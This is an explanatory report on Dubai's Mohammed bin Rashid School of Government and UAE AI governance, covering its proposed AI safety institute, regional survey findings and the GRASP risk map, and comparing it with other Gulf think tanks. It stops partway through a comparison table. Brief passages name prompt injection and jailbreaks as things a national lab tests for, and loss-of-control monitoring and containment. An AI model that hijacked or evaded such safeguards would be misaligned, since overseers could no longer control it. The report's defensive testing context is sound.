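# The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government: influence and independence in Gulf AI governance

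## The school and its place in the UAE's AI plans

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) is a public policy school and research institute owned by the government of Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It awards degrees in public administration, trains officials from Dubai and other Arab governments, and publishes research on public policy, including AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use AI). The school therefore advises governments on AI while belonging to one of them. Both its influence and its freedom to give that advice depend on its position within the state.

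The school opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, in partnership with Harvard's public policy school, the Harvard Kennedy School. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, now ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE, was behind its creation. The partnership operated through the Dubai Initiative, a joint venture begun in 2004 at the Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which paid for fellowships, research grants, internships and conferences. The initiative closed on 31 December 2011. Harvard's role in teaching was limited. A Kennedy School faculty committee advised on the master's programme in public administration, but the two schools had little contact and the Dubai school alone awarded the degree. The programme's first class, of 32 students, graduated in December 2009.

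In 2013 the crown prince of Dubai, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, renamed the Dubai School of Government the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, after his father. The school's *Dubai School of Government Renamed after Sheikh Mohammed* records his hope that it would become a major source of support for government work in the UAE and across the Arab region, which is still a fair description of its job. Besides offering degrees and executive courses, the school has a Policy Research Department, a think tank that writes most of the school's AI reports, and a newer Centre for the Future of Government. Fadi Salem directs both, according to *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026), an article in Al Bayan, a newspaper that belongs to the state-owned group Dubai Media. The centre's projects include surveys of AI adoption, a free course for Arab public employees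 and GRASP, which matches AI risks to methods for reducing them.

### Dubai and the federation

The UAE has two layers of government, and the same people often hold posts in both. Each emirate has its own ruler and administration. The federal government in Abu Dhabi, the capital, makes laws for the whole country and runs defence and foreign policy. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid rules Dubai and is also federal vice-president and prime minister. Sheikh Hamdan chairs the Executive Council of Dubai, the emirate's main governing body, and is also federal deputy prime minister and minister of defence. The federal president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, rules Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest emirate.

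A decision that Sheikh Mohammed announces through Dubai's media office may therefore be a federal one. Whether it is federal matters because the school is a Dubai body, while the largest computing projects, the chip agreements and the biggest state-backed AI companies belong to Abu Dhabi and the federation.

### Campuses, chips and agents

In 2017, the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI. Its national AI strategy runs to 2031 and aims for 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in additional growth, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

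The most visible project is a computing campus near Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of its first phase, a one-gigawatt data centre. The full campus is planned to reach five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the site as the largest of its kind outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, leads the work. The UAE's ambassador in Washington listed OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as its partners (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

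MGX, a state-backed investment company, funds the same ambitions. The country's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council launched it in March 2024 with G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy in Washington (2024). Within a year, MGX had joined OpenAI and SoftBank in announcing the $500 billion Stargate Project to build AI infrastructure in the United States, and Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both deals. OpenAI has since signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, Lee (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

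War with Iran has since changed the building plans. State-backed companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their staff at the height of the fighting, according to people familiar with the project cited in Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But Iran had named the site as a target, and days later *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the UAE was replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites.

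All of this depends on American chips, and therefore on US export controls. The framework for cooperation is the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* is advocacy aimed at an American audience, but it is useful for dates. A first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026. In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into export category A:5, which lets its government and approved companies obtain certain controlled goods without a licence. The UAE has in turn moved closer to the United States. It joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on economic security, in January 2026. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported that in November it also signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology.

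In April 2026 the UAE's federal government gave itself two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks and make decisions with little human direction. Every federal entity then had 90 days to select, design and begin introducing its own agentic service, with ministers and department heads answerable for the result, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that an AI system had been an advisory member of the boards of federal entities since January.

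On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved an AI adviser for itself. It consists of 32 specialised AI assistants that analyse policies, legislation and strategies, estimate their effects, review practice abroad, make recommendations and help ministers follow up on decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). In late November the UAE unveiled a federal platform, FedAI (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026), and two days later 17 new partners joined a government AI network (The National, *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join*, 2026).

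### Who decides AI policy

Two of the main federal bodies took their present form in 2026. In April Sheikh Mohammed turned the Ministerial Development Council into the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* sets out its powers. In June he approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that reports directly to the Cabinet (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*). The Authority takes over the work of the AI minister's office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator, and a federal data office that, according to Morgan Lewis, never became fully operational.

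| Body | Level | Head | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Federal | Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister | Takes the final decision on federal policies and programmes |
| Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development | Federal | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, vice-president | Reviews draft policies, laws and strategies for the Cabinet; supervises AI projects across federal entities |
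| Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority | Federal | Omar Sultan Al Olama, minister of state for AI | Leads the national AI strategy, proposes laws, sets standards, ensures that federal entities comply |
| Cyber Security Council | Federal | Mohamed Al-Kuwaiti, head of cybersecurity | Governs the national laboratory that tests and certifies AI systems |
| Executive Council of Dubai | Dubai | Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed | Governs the emirate, including its own use of AI |
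| Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government | Dubai | Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, chief executive | Researches, advises and trains; makes no rules |

Rules have lagged behind AI deployment, which leaves plenty of work for advisers with good ideas about regulation. Morgan Lewis pointed out in June 2026 that the 2021 federal data protection law still had no implementing regulations and no clearly designated supervisor for private companies. Meanwhile, financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own data protection regimes, were issuing decisions and imposing sanctions.

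The school can propose a federal institution, but it has no formal place among the federal bodies that would act on such ideas, a chain that runs from the Authority through the Ministerial Council to the Cabinet. The ruler it is named after chairs the Cabinet, and the officials who take its courses work in the departments that apply policy. These connections give its reports a chance of reaching the right people, but little more. The school also has competition as an adviser. The Authority's mandate covers research, development and technical advice, and the Cabinet's AI adviser now does much of what a policy school does for a government, surveying foreign practice and recommending policy.

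### The case for a UAE AI safety institute

In July 2025, two months after the US agreement, the school made its most direct attempt to shape federal AI policy. Its policy brief *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* proposes a UAE AI safety institute, a public body that would test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The proposal is modelled on the United Kingdom's institute, which began as a taskforce in April 2023 and became the first of its kind. Others followed. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* groups the early institutes' core work into research, international cooperation and standards development, and adds that they generally lack regulatory power.

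The school argues in the brief that the UAE has made great progress in developing and deploying AI and has strong foreign partners, but has not converted these into global leadership in AI security. Abu Dhabi is to host computing capacity that could serve nearly half the world's population within a 2,000-mile radius, so a failure there would harm people well beyond the UAE. The school also wants to protect $1 trillion of Emirati investment in new technologies, and warns that time is running out for governance to keep up with construction. In its summary, the school argues largely from national position, presenting the institute as necessary for the country's AI ambitions and as a chance to shape global norms, and cites no accident or dangerous model as the reason to act.

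The school believes three advantages equip the UAE for the task. One is an established strength in cybersecurity, especially in detecting and containing threats. This experience is relevant but covers only part of the field, because an institute like Britain's also studies what a model can do when nobody has attacked it. Another is the scale of state investment through MGX and G42. That money could certainly pay for an institute, but the institute's most important subjects would then be companies backed by its own government, so it would need protection from that government.

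The remaining advantage, the UAE's standing as a trusted partner to competing AI powers, has weakened most. The claim was plausible because the UAE dealt with both the United States and China. But at the first meeting of the US-UAE working group on AI in March 2026, Emirati officials spoke of deepening alignment with American technology and standards while keeping sovereign control of their decisions, according to the US State Department's account in The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). Ambassador Al Otaiba said on the UAE Embassy's site, "We are not hedging." The UAE may still talk to all sides, but a Chinese developer would have reason to hesitate before giving a model to an Emirati institute for testing.

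The school proposes that the institute work on advanced AI security research, verification mechanisms, and international coordination. The early institutes also do security research and coordinate internationally. Verification fits the UAE's situation because the country has promised the United States that it can show where American technology is and who uses it.

The brief's strongest practical argument is that an institute would align with the security obligations in the US partnership, which demands robust safeguards for American technology. The National (2025), citing the ambassador's statement, reported that approved UAE organisations acquiring controlled US technology must follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, third-party validation and oversight by both governments, under what the two governments call a Regulated Technology Environment. An institute with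 technical staff could help with the audits and validation.

Yet the American conditions match a safety institute's work less closely than the brief suggests. They mainly concern diversion, meaning whether chips leave the country or unauthorised users reach them. A safety institute usually studies how AI models behave and what harm they could do. A data centre might account for every chip and still run a dangerous model. According to the UAE Embassy, G42 is also piloting a system to address diversion, which uses cryptography to track workloads and gives US partners a live view of American AI chips in the UAE. If that satisfies Washington, the partnership gives less reason for an institute than it seemed to in July 2025.

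### What followed the brief

The UAE does not appear to have created an AI safety institute by early December 2026. The nearest thing to one is the National AI Test and Validation Lab, which Open Innovation AI (2026), one of the companies involved, announced on 4 May with the UAE Cyber Security Council and Cisco. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems* reported that the Cyber Security Council governs the lab, whose clients are government entities, critical infrastructure operators and private organisations that deploy AI at scale.

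According to TradeArabia, the lab tests a model's robustness and safety, its resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a system) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards), and the integrity of its weights. It also tests for leaks of private data, the risks of letting AI agents use software tools, and compliance with UAE rules. A system that passes receives a national certification mark.

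The lab does verification, one of the functions the school had proposed, and it certifies products, which safety institutes do not usually do. Its work is otherwise narrower than theirs. The tests resemble a security audit of systems that clients want to deploy, and only the check on agents comes close to the loss-of-control questions that safety institutes elsewhere study. Cisco is also a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, so the lab is not independent of the industry it serves. A month later, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority took on national standards and international coordination. Together, the two bodies have much of the role that the brief wanted to give a single institution, but there is no sign yet that either will have the research programme on advanced AI that would make it a safety institute.

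It is unclear whether the brief influenced these decisions. Dubai Media Office's announcement of the Authority mentions neither the school nor a safety institute, and neither does the April notice about the Ministerial Council. Government announcements seldom credit their sources, so the omission does not show that nobody read the brief. The order of events is also weak evidence of influence, because safety was already part of official policy. The UAE Government's *The UAEs International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists it among six principles, and *The National Cyber Security Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, also from the government, sets minimum security requirements for anyone adopting AI. The lab also has a simpler explanation. It opened within weeks of the federal decision to give half of government work to AI agents, and Open Innovation AI presented it as an answer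 to the country's accelerating adoption of AI. A government moving that quickly would have needed somewhere to test its agents even if the school had not asked for an institute the year before.

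## What the school's AI research says and who uses it

The safety institute brief was addressed to one government, but most of the school's other recent AI research covers the wider region. One of its main sources of new data is a survey of 327 small and medium-sized AI and digital firms in ten MENA countries, which Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem report in *Bridging the AI Divide* (2025). The survey covered the firms' technology, funding, infrastructure and dealings with regulators. The study also drew on policy roundtables, workshops and dozens of interviews. A grant from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded it.

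### What the firms reported

About 69% of firms rated their country's AI ecosystem good or excellent, and only about 9% rated it poor or worse. They gave funding the worst ratings of any part of the ecosystem, and about 15% reported relying on personal loans to finance AI projects. The infrastructure problem they chose most often was the cost of electricity, followed by unreliable internet and then expensive internet.

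The firms saw both benefits and drawbacks in regulation. Their most common complaints were that rules raised costs and slowed innovation, but more respondents said rules made AI secure and trustworthy, or opened markets. Almost a third (31.5%) had run into conflicting rules between MENA countries, which is useful for governments to know because none of them can fix the problem alone.

The survey asked firms to pick the three government actions that would help them most, and the ranking of their answers is safer to use than the percentages. The four leading answers were research funding (25.5%), AI training (24.4%), clear and supportive regulation (22.3%) and financial incentives (17.9%), which together come to about 90%. If these were percentages of firms, and each firm chose three actions, all the options together should total about 300%. They are more likely percentages of all the choices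 made. In that case, as many as two-thirds of firms wanted clearer regulation, far more than the "nearly one-quarter" that Alkhoudi and colleagues give.

Self-reporting is another weakness. About 88% of firms agreed that they had the skilled AI staff they needed, yet only around a third rated the supply of talent in their country positively. The paper's explanation is sensible. A firm running a small pilot may need only two or three specialists, and would discover a shortage if it tried something bigger. Answers about ethics probably have a similar bias. Some 73% said they had at least partly introduced risk assessments for their AI systems, but only a quarter had fully introduced third-party evaluation, so the evidence of responsible practice at most of these firms is their own account.

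### What the sample can support

Alkhoudi and colleagues do not explain how they recruited the firms, when they ran the survey or how many firms declined. They acknowledge that the sample leans towards technology start-ups and small firms that already run on cloud services. The survey therefore describes companies with an interest in AI and cannot be used to estimate how common AI is among small businesses in general.

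The distribution by country is also uneven. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of firms.

| Country | Share of sample | Number of firms implied |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 25.1% | 82 |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8% | 55 |
| Morocco | 16.5% | 54 |
| Bahrain | 8.6% | 28 |
| Jordan | 8.0% | 26 |
| Qatar | 6.4% | 21 |
| Kuwait | 6.1% | 20 |
| Egypt | 5.8% | 19 |
| Oman | 5.2% | 17 |
| Tunisia | 1.5% | 5 |

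About 68% of the firms are from the six Gulf states, so a "MENA" average is largely a Gulf average. Bahrain, one of the smallest countries in the region, has more firms in the sample than Egypt, the most populous. The sample includes five Tunisian firms, which is enough for interviews but too few for statistics.

Alkhoudi, Shaer and Salem also published a separate report on the Emirati firms, *The Artificial Intelligence SMEs Ecosystem in the UAE*. It counts 81 firms and gives their share of the regional total as 25.1%, but 81 of 327 is 24.8%. The regional percentages imply 82 Emirati firms, and with 82 the ten countries add up to exactly 327, so one firm was probably lost between the two reports, though this doesn't change any conclusion.

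The headline finding of the UAE report is that 99% of the firms use or are exploring generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The firms came from a sample of AI and digital companies, so near-universal interest in AI is unsurprising. The report presents the figure alongside the fact that small and medium-sized enterprises make up 94% of the country's companies, which may lead readers to apply it to the whole economy. The figure also covers very different degrees of use. About 23% were only running basic trials, and around 9% had enterprise subscriptions.

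The sample of 81 Emirati firms is too small for reliable comparisons between the UAE and the region. Even if the firms had been chosen at random, a percentage near the middle of the range would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Some 73% of the Emirati firms had taken machine learning at least as far as a pilot, against roughly 65% across the region, but that gap could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in intellectual property, which about 9% of the Emirati firms (seven firms) had registered abroad, compared with 6% regionally.

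The contrast in infrastructure is more believable because it has an obvious cause, the UAE's good power and internet networks. Few Emirati firms complained about power cuts or slow internet, and they worried instead about the price of graphics processors and large-scale storage. But the regional figures used for comparison differ between the two reports, and one of them seems to have matched figures to the wrong problems. In the UAE report, 19.9% of firms across the region cite unreliable internet and 16.7% cite unreliable electricity. In the regional report, nearly 20% cite the cost of electricity and 16.7% the cost of internet access, while 17.9% cite unreliable internet and 14% unreliable electricity.

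A more serious inconsistency concerns which Arab states have joined the OECD's AI Principles, non-binding standards from a group of mostly rich democracies. The regional report names Egypt and Saudi Arabia as the only Arab states to have formally adopted them. The UAE report lists the UAE as a signatory. An academic paper co-written by another member of the school's staff marks all six Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia, as non-participants. These accounts cannot all be right, and who has joined is a basic question for a school that advises Arab governments on international AI rules.

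The survey still gives a reasonable picture of what worries the region's AI start-ups, and the UAE report contains some direct criticism of conditions at home. Alkhoudi and colleagues point out that internet calling services and virtual private networks remain costly or restricted in the UAE, which raises costs for start-ups. They also recommend an independent national advisory council on AI ethics. The survey is best read as a large consultation, and policymakers should be wary of using it to rank countries.

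### From firms to governments

In February 2026 the school turned to policy advice with *Charting AI Governance Future in the Arab Region*, a roadmap that aims to help Arab states operate within AI rules that others have written and gain more say over future ones. It proposes clearer regulation, mechanisms for responsible AI, alignment across borders, and support for infrastructure, talent, research, capital and intellectual property.

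These aims closely match the survey's complaints. The concern with intellectual property, for example, fits the finding that more than 40% of firms had suffered theft or misuse of their digital assets. The aims are harder to pursue across the whole Arab region because starting conditions differ so much between countries. Alkhoudi and colleagues reject a single approach for the region, and a start-up that struggles to pay for electricity needs different help from one that cannot find enough graphics processors.

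*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the national AI strategies of all six Gulf states, along with related laws and policies, and gives a better view of what governments have committed to. Melodena Stephens works at the school, and her co-authors are at institutions in Kuwait and Bahrain. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and its account of the method is much fuller than the survey's. Two of the researchers coded the documents against a prepared list of themes so that they could compare results. Their agreement reached 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

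Their main finding is that the Gulf states practise "soft regulation", publishing strategies and ethical principles but passing few binding rules. None had a comprehensive AI law. In 2024 the authors counted four new governance documents across the region against one new AI provision in law. Soft regulation lets governments move quickly but risks what the authors call ethicswashing, where a state announces principles that nobody can enforce. They also found that civil society had little part in policy anywhere in the Gulf.

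All six strategies mention privacy and five mention accountability, but only three mention human oversight, and only three mention robustness and safety. Albous and colleagues also scored each principle with a formula from text analysis, ln(6/*n*), where *n* is the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy scores ln(1), or zero. "Benefit to humanity", which only Qatar's strategy mentions, gets the highest possible score, ln(6), or 1.79. The simple counts are more informative, because the formula measures how unusual a principle is, and readers who take a high score as a sign of importance will get the order backwards.

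The authors rate the UAE highest, both for linking its AI strategy to political and economic plans and for involving groups outside government. The evidence for the second judgement is weaker. Their examples include G42, the Abu Dhabi start-up hub Hub71 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, but all three have close ties to the state, so they provide little evidence about whether outsiders can affect policy. The authors also treat the UAE's 2021 data protection law as a sign of commitment to wider participation, although it still lacked implementing regulations in June 2026. They acknowledge that a study of documents can miss what happens in practice.

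The paper also contradicts itself about Bahrain. It counts a Bahraini document among its six national strategies and states that every Gulf state has a comprehensive one, then attributes Bahrain's weak political commitment to the lack of such a strategy. Still, the finding about soft regulation does not depend on Bahrain, and it is the most useful general conclusion in this group of studies.

### GRASP, a map of risks and remedies

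GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness) is an online database rather than a study. *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists eight risk areas: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious or criminal use; social, economic and environmental harms; system failures; loss of control; and races between developers of advanced AI.

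*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes a collection of articles on AI risks and remedies. Each risk has its own article, with a definition, the main causes, related risks and links to possible remedies. Each remedy also has an article, covering how the method works, what tools exist and where it falls short. A separate type of article covers methods still under development. Tags record the type of harm, the kind of AI and whether the issue arises before or after release. A reader worried about loss of control, for instance, would find articles on monitoring systems that look for anomalies and containment methods that isolate a system behaving dangerously.

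GRASP's main contribution is linking risks to remedies, since earlier databases mostly listed risks. A risk with few links is supposed to reveal a gap that governments or funders could fill. This is a good idea, but it depends on how complete the database is. A missing link might mean that nobody has found a remedy, or only that nobody has written the article. The database had about 80 articles in March 2025, so the second explanation would often have been plausible. ITEdgeNews (2025), reporting the launch a month earlier, gave much larger numbers, with more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. One article can cover several solutions, which may account for some of the difference.

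GRASP also does not show which remedies work best. Hodes and Corruble describe it mainly as a catalogue and advise organisations to consult experts before choosing a method. An official could use it to learn which remedies exist, but would need other evidence before requiring a company to adopt one.

The school led the project and supplied staff and some of the money, but other organisations did much of the research. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, ran the literature review and designed the classification. Apart Research, a safety research group, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also contributed. The rest of the funding came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the Tokyo support centre of a Japanese government research institute. Few AI safety projects have partners in Paris, Beijing, Tokyo and the Gulf, and bringing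 them together may be the school's most distinctive achievement in this project.

The plan was to add GRASP to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it is unclear whether this happened. Hodes and Corruble thank the OECD's AI team for developing the platform that hosts the map, but their report leaves the web address blank. MBRSG's page, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*, still describes publication on the OECD site as a future step. The newest entries in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, from October and November 2026, do not include GRASP, though an entry from 2025 would be further back. A listing would prove little anyway, because anyone with a suitable tool can submit it and the OECD neither vets nor endorses the contents.

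Maintenance is a bigger concern. According to the article on the OECD site, updates would be continuous, but Hodes and Corruble said the schedule would depend on funding. A map of AI safety methods last updated in early 2025 would now be badly out of date.

### Who uses the work

GRASP has the clearest record of outside attention, but much of that attention involves the people who made it. Hodes leads GRASP as a fellow of the school and co-led SAFE, the project at the Global Partnership on AI that received the map. The Partnership is an international body that joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Its members did not approve the report that carries its name, so the name does not show that governments have taken up the work. The article on the OECD site has a disclaimer that it gives only its authors' views. The ITEdgeNews article mentions GRASP but does not rely on its results. It reads like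 a press release, and Hodes is the only person it quotes.

Bringing people together has given the school good access to prominent AI experts. It launched the GRASP database in Paris in February 2025 at AI Safety Connect, an event held alongside the AI Action Summit. According to ITEdgeNews, the attendees included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan, a Chinese expert on AI governance. Their attendance does not show that they use the database.

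The company survey gave the school closer contact with people who write rules. Its acknowledgements list contributors from ministries or regulators in Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Oman and Qatar. They name nobody from a UAE federal ministry or a Saudi ministry, although those two governments have some of the region's largest AI programmes. Some interviewees were anonymous, so the list is incomplete. It doesn't show whether the officials later used the results, and it remains unclear whether Gulf governments cite the school in their own AI policies.

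Seats on advisory bodies offer a more direct route to influence. Cyrus Hodes's MBRSG staff profile describes him as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI and a former adviser to the UAE's AI minister, so he can bring ideas into officials' discussions. But he is a non-resident fellow with several other roles, including partner in a fund that invests in responsible AI. The connections are largely his own, and the school would lose much of this access if he left.

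Training could reach far more people. The school aims to train 25 million Arab officials. Enrolment and completion figures would show how many it has reached, but the effect of the training would still be hard to trace, because an official who learns to question an AI supplier's claims may make better purchases for years without ever citing the school.

Policy influence is a stricter test than any of these, because it requires a government decision that would have gone differently without the research. The proposed ethics council is a good case to check because the recommendation is specific. The federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority does some related work, but it answers to the Cabinet and so lacks the independence that Alkhoudi and colleagues wanted. As with the safety institute, the government created something related to what the school proposed, but there is no clear sign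 that the school's advice was the reason.

Closer agreement between the school's recommendations and government policy would still be weak evidence of the school's influence. MBRSG describes the Policy Research Department's objectives as aligned with the UAE's national plans. When the school recommends something and the government later does it, the school may have persuaded the government or may have recommended what it knew the government already wanted.

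## How the school compares with other institutes working on the region

Other institutes that write about AI in the Gulf also need governments or companies for money, data or an audience. Five that have worked on AI governance since the start of 2025 are TRENDS and the Dubai Future Foundation in the UAE, the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics in Riyadh, the Middle East Institute in Washington and the Access to Knowledge for Development Center in Cairo. There is little sign that the private and foreign institutes are bolder on AI than the school, even though the government of Dubai owns the school.

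### Two institutes in the UAE

TRENDS Research & Advisory opened in Abu Dhabi in 2014 and renamed itself TRENDS Group in 2026. Its profile, *Foreseeing the future through knowledge*, describes it as independent and privately owned. Its founder, Ahmed Al Hamli, called it fully independent in The National's *New think tank to add Emirati voice to international debate*, and said its clients included governments. Both claims of independence may be true, but a private firm that sells research to governments has a commercial reason to please them. Abu Dhabi's economic development department has agreed to carry out joint studies and polls with TRENDS (ADDED, 2024). Abu Dhabi Customs also has a research agreement with TRENDS, and describes it as in line with the UAE government's directions.

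TRENDS (2026) released its main work on AI governance, *The Algorithmic State*, in February at the World Governments Summit, the UAE's annual conference for officials. The study draws on literature reviews, case studies, expert interviews and scenarios. It distinguishes AI that helps with a single task from AI built into how an institution governs, and it attributes most governance failures to a poor fit between the technology and laws, institutional standards or democratic values. TRENDS recommends ethical principles, human oversight and public participation, and warns that AI without transparency can damage trust. This is a demanding standard for the UAE, where an AI system already advises the boards of federal bodies, but TRENDS did not apply it to any country in its announcement. The year before, it published a report on AI's economic impact that stressed the UAE's leadership in AI investment,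 according to HiDubai Focus' *TRENDS Unveils AI Research at AI Everything Global Summit 2025* (2025).

The Dubai Future Foundation is closer to the school. Sheikh Hamdan, who chairs the Executive Council of Dubai, also chairs the foundation's board, and the foundation oversees the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, according to Dubai Protocol's *Second edition of Dubai AI Week 2026 to take place in April* (2026). That centre carries out the emirate's AI plan. The foundation can influence policy more directly than the school can because it runs part of the programme it studies.

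In June 2026 the foundation and the technology company IBM published a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in 20 countries. IBM (2026) announced that the UAE was ahead of its peers because about 20% of organisations there were introducing AI governance platforms, compared with 12% worldwide. If the executives were spread evenly across the countries, only about 50 came from the UAE, and the eight-point gap could well be due to chance. IBM also sells software for managing AI systems, so it has an interest in finding that companies need more of it. The survey also found that only 13% of UAE organisations applied a comprehensive governance framework to all their AI projects, which is less flattering but probably more useful to officials.

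### Saudi Arabia's ethics centre

The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) has a strong claim to independence on paper. Its statute, approved by the Saudi cabinet, gives it financial and administrative independence, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*. ICAIRE is also one of more than 100 "Category 2" centres, which work under the auspices of UNESCO but are not part of it. The statute lets ICAIRE charge fees and accept donations, grants and endowments, as MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center* reported, so it could in time receive income from outside the state.

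In practice the centre is close to the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government's AI agency. OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025) records the centre's independence and, on the same page, lists SDAIA as the organisation responsible for it. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, signed for the Saudi government in its three-way agreement with UNESCO and the centre. He was also chairman of the centre's board, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*.

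Much of ICAIRE's output is reference and training material, including courses, policy guidance and a glossary of AI terms in Arabic, English and French. Its strength is diplomacy. Specialists from Oman, Bahrain, Egypt, Morocco, Jordan, Libya and Palestine took part in a series of its meetings, as did representatives of UNESCO, the Arab League and the Gulf Cooperation Council, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries*. In September 2026 it helped SDAIA and UNESCO host a global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. At the opening, Al-Ghamdi argued that countries should share common principles but fit their policies to their own priorities and cultures, as Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported.

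That approach leaves each government a lot of room to decide what ethical AI means. ICAIRE could help by judging how well governments, including its own, follow the principles. Instead, it took the UNESCO Global Forum as confirmation of Riyadh's advanced standing in AI ethics, according to *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing* (Hassan, 2026).

### Washington and Cairo

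The Middle East Institute is a non-profit in Washington that accepts donations. It promises in a note beneath *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape* (Soliman, 2023) that it alone has editorial control over its work, and it links to a list of donors, which readers can check for Gulf governments and companies. Mohammed Soliman, who then ran the institute's technology programme, may have had another interest, as the author note discloses that he also worked in the Middle East practice of McLarty Associates, a consultancy.

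Soliman has since written the institute's main AI report, *From Crude to Compute* (Middle East Institute, 2025). It proposes that the six Gulf states build a shared AI "stack", meaning the layers of technology from energy and chips up to applications, in partnership with the United States. The institute promoted the report in *The GCC AI Stack* (Middle East Institute, 2025) as the first comprehensive roadmap of its kind, two months before the school published its own roadmap for Arab states. Soliman is mainly interested in the Gulf's place in the contest between the United States and China, and his *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026) describes AI as a hedge against declining income and influence from oil. The school is more concerned with rules and the firms that have to follow them.

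The Middle East Institute is especially useful on weaknesses that Gulf governments have little reason to publicise. Its recent analyses, collected in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cover the shortage of water for data centres and the Iranian drone strikes of March 2026, which hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. In a commentary on AI for Carnegie's Middle East centre, Nur Arafeh argues that uneven investment will widen inequality between countries in the region. Carnegie lists the piece alongside Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

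Institutes that take Gulf or company money can still publish criticism. Google paid for the Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026), and the centre behind the report also receives money from the UAE embassy. The report still finds that the UAE needs stronger ethical safeguards and that its regulation is at an early stage. These criticisms are fair but general, and a government could accept them without changing how any ministry or police force uses AI.

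The Access to Knowledge for Development Center belongs to the business school of the American University in Cairo. Its founding director, the economist Nagla Rizk, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence Futures for the Arab Region* (2025) with four others. It is a publication of the UN Economic and Social Commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), whose members are Arab governments.

| Institute | Ownership and money | Work on AI governance | Official users and partners | Criticism of governments' use of AI |
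|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRENDS | Private; has government clients | *The Algorithmic State* | Abu Dhabi agencies, through research agreements | General warnings about AI without oversight |
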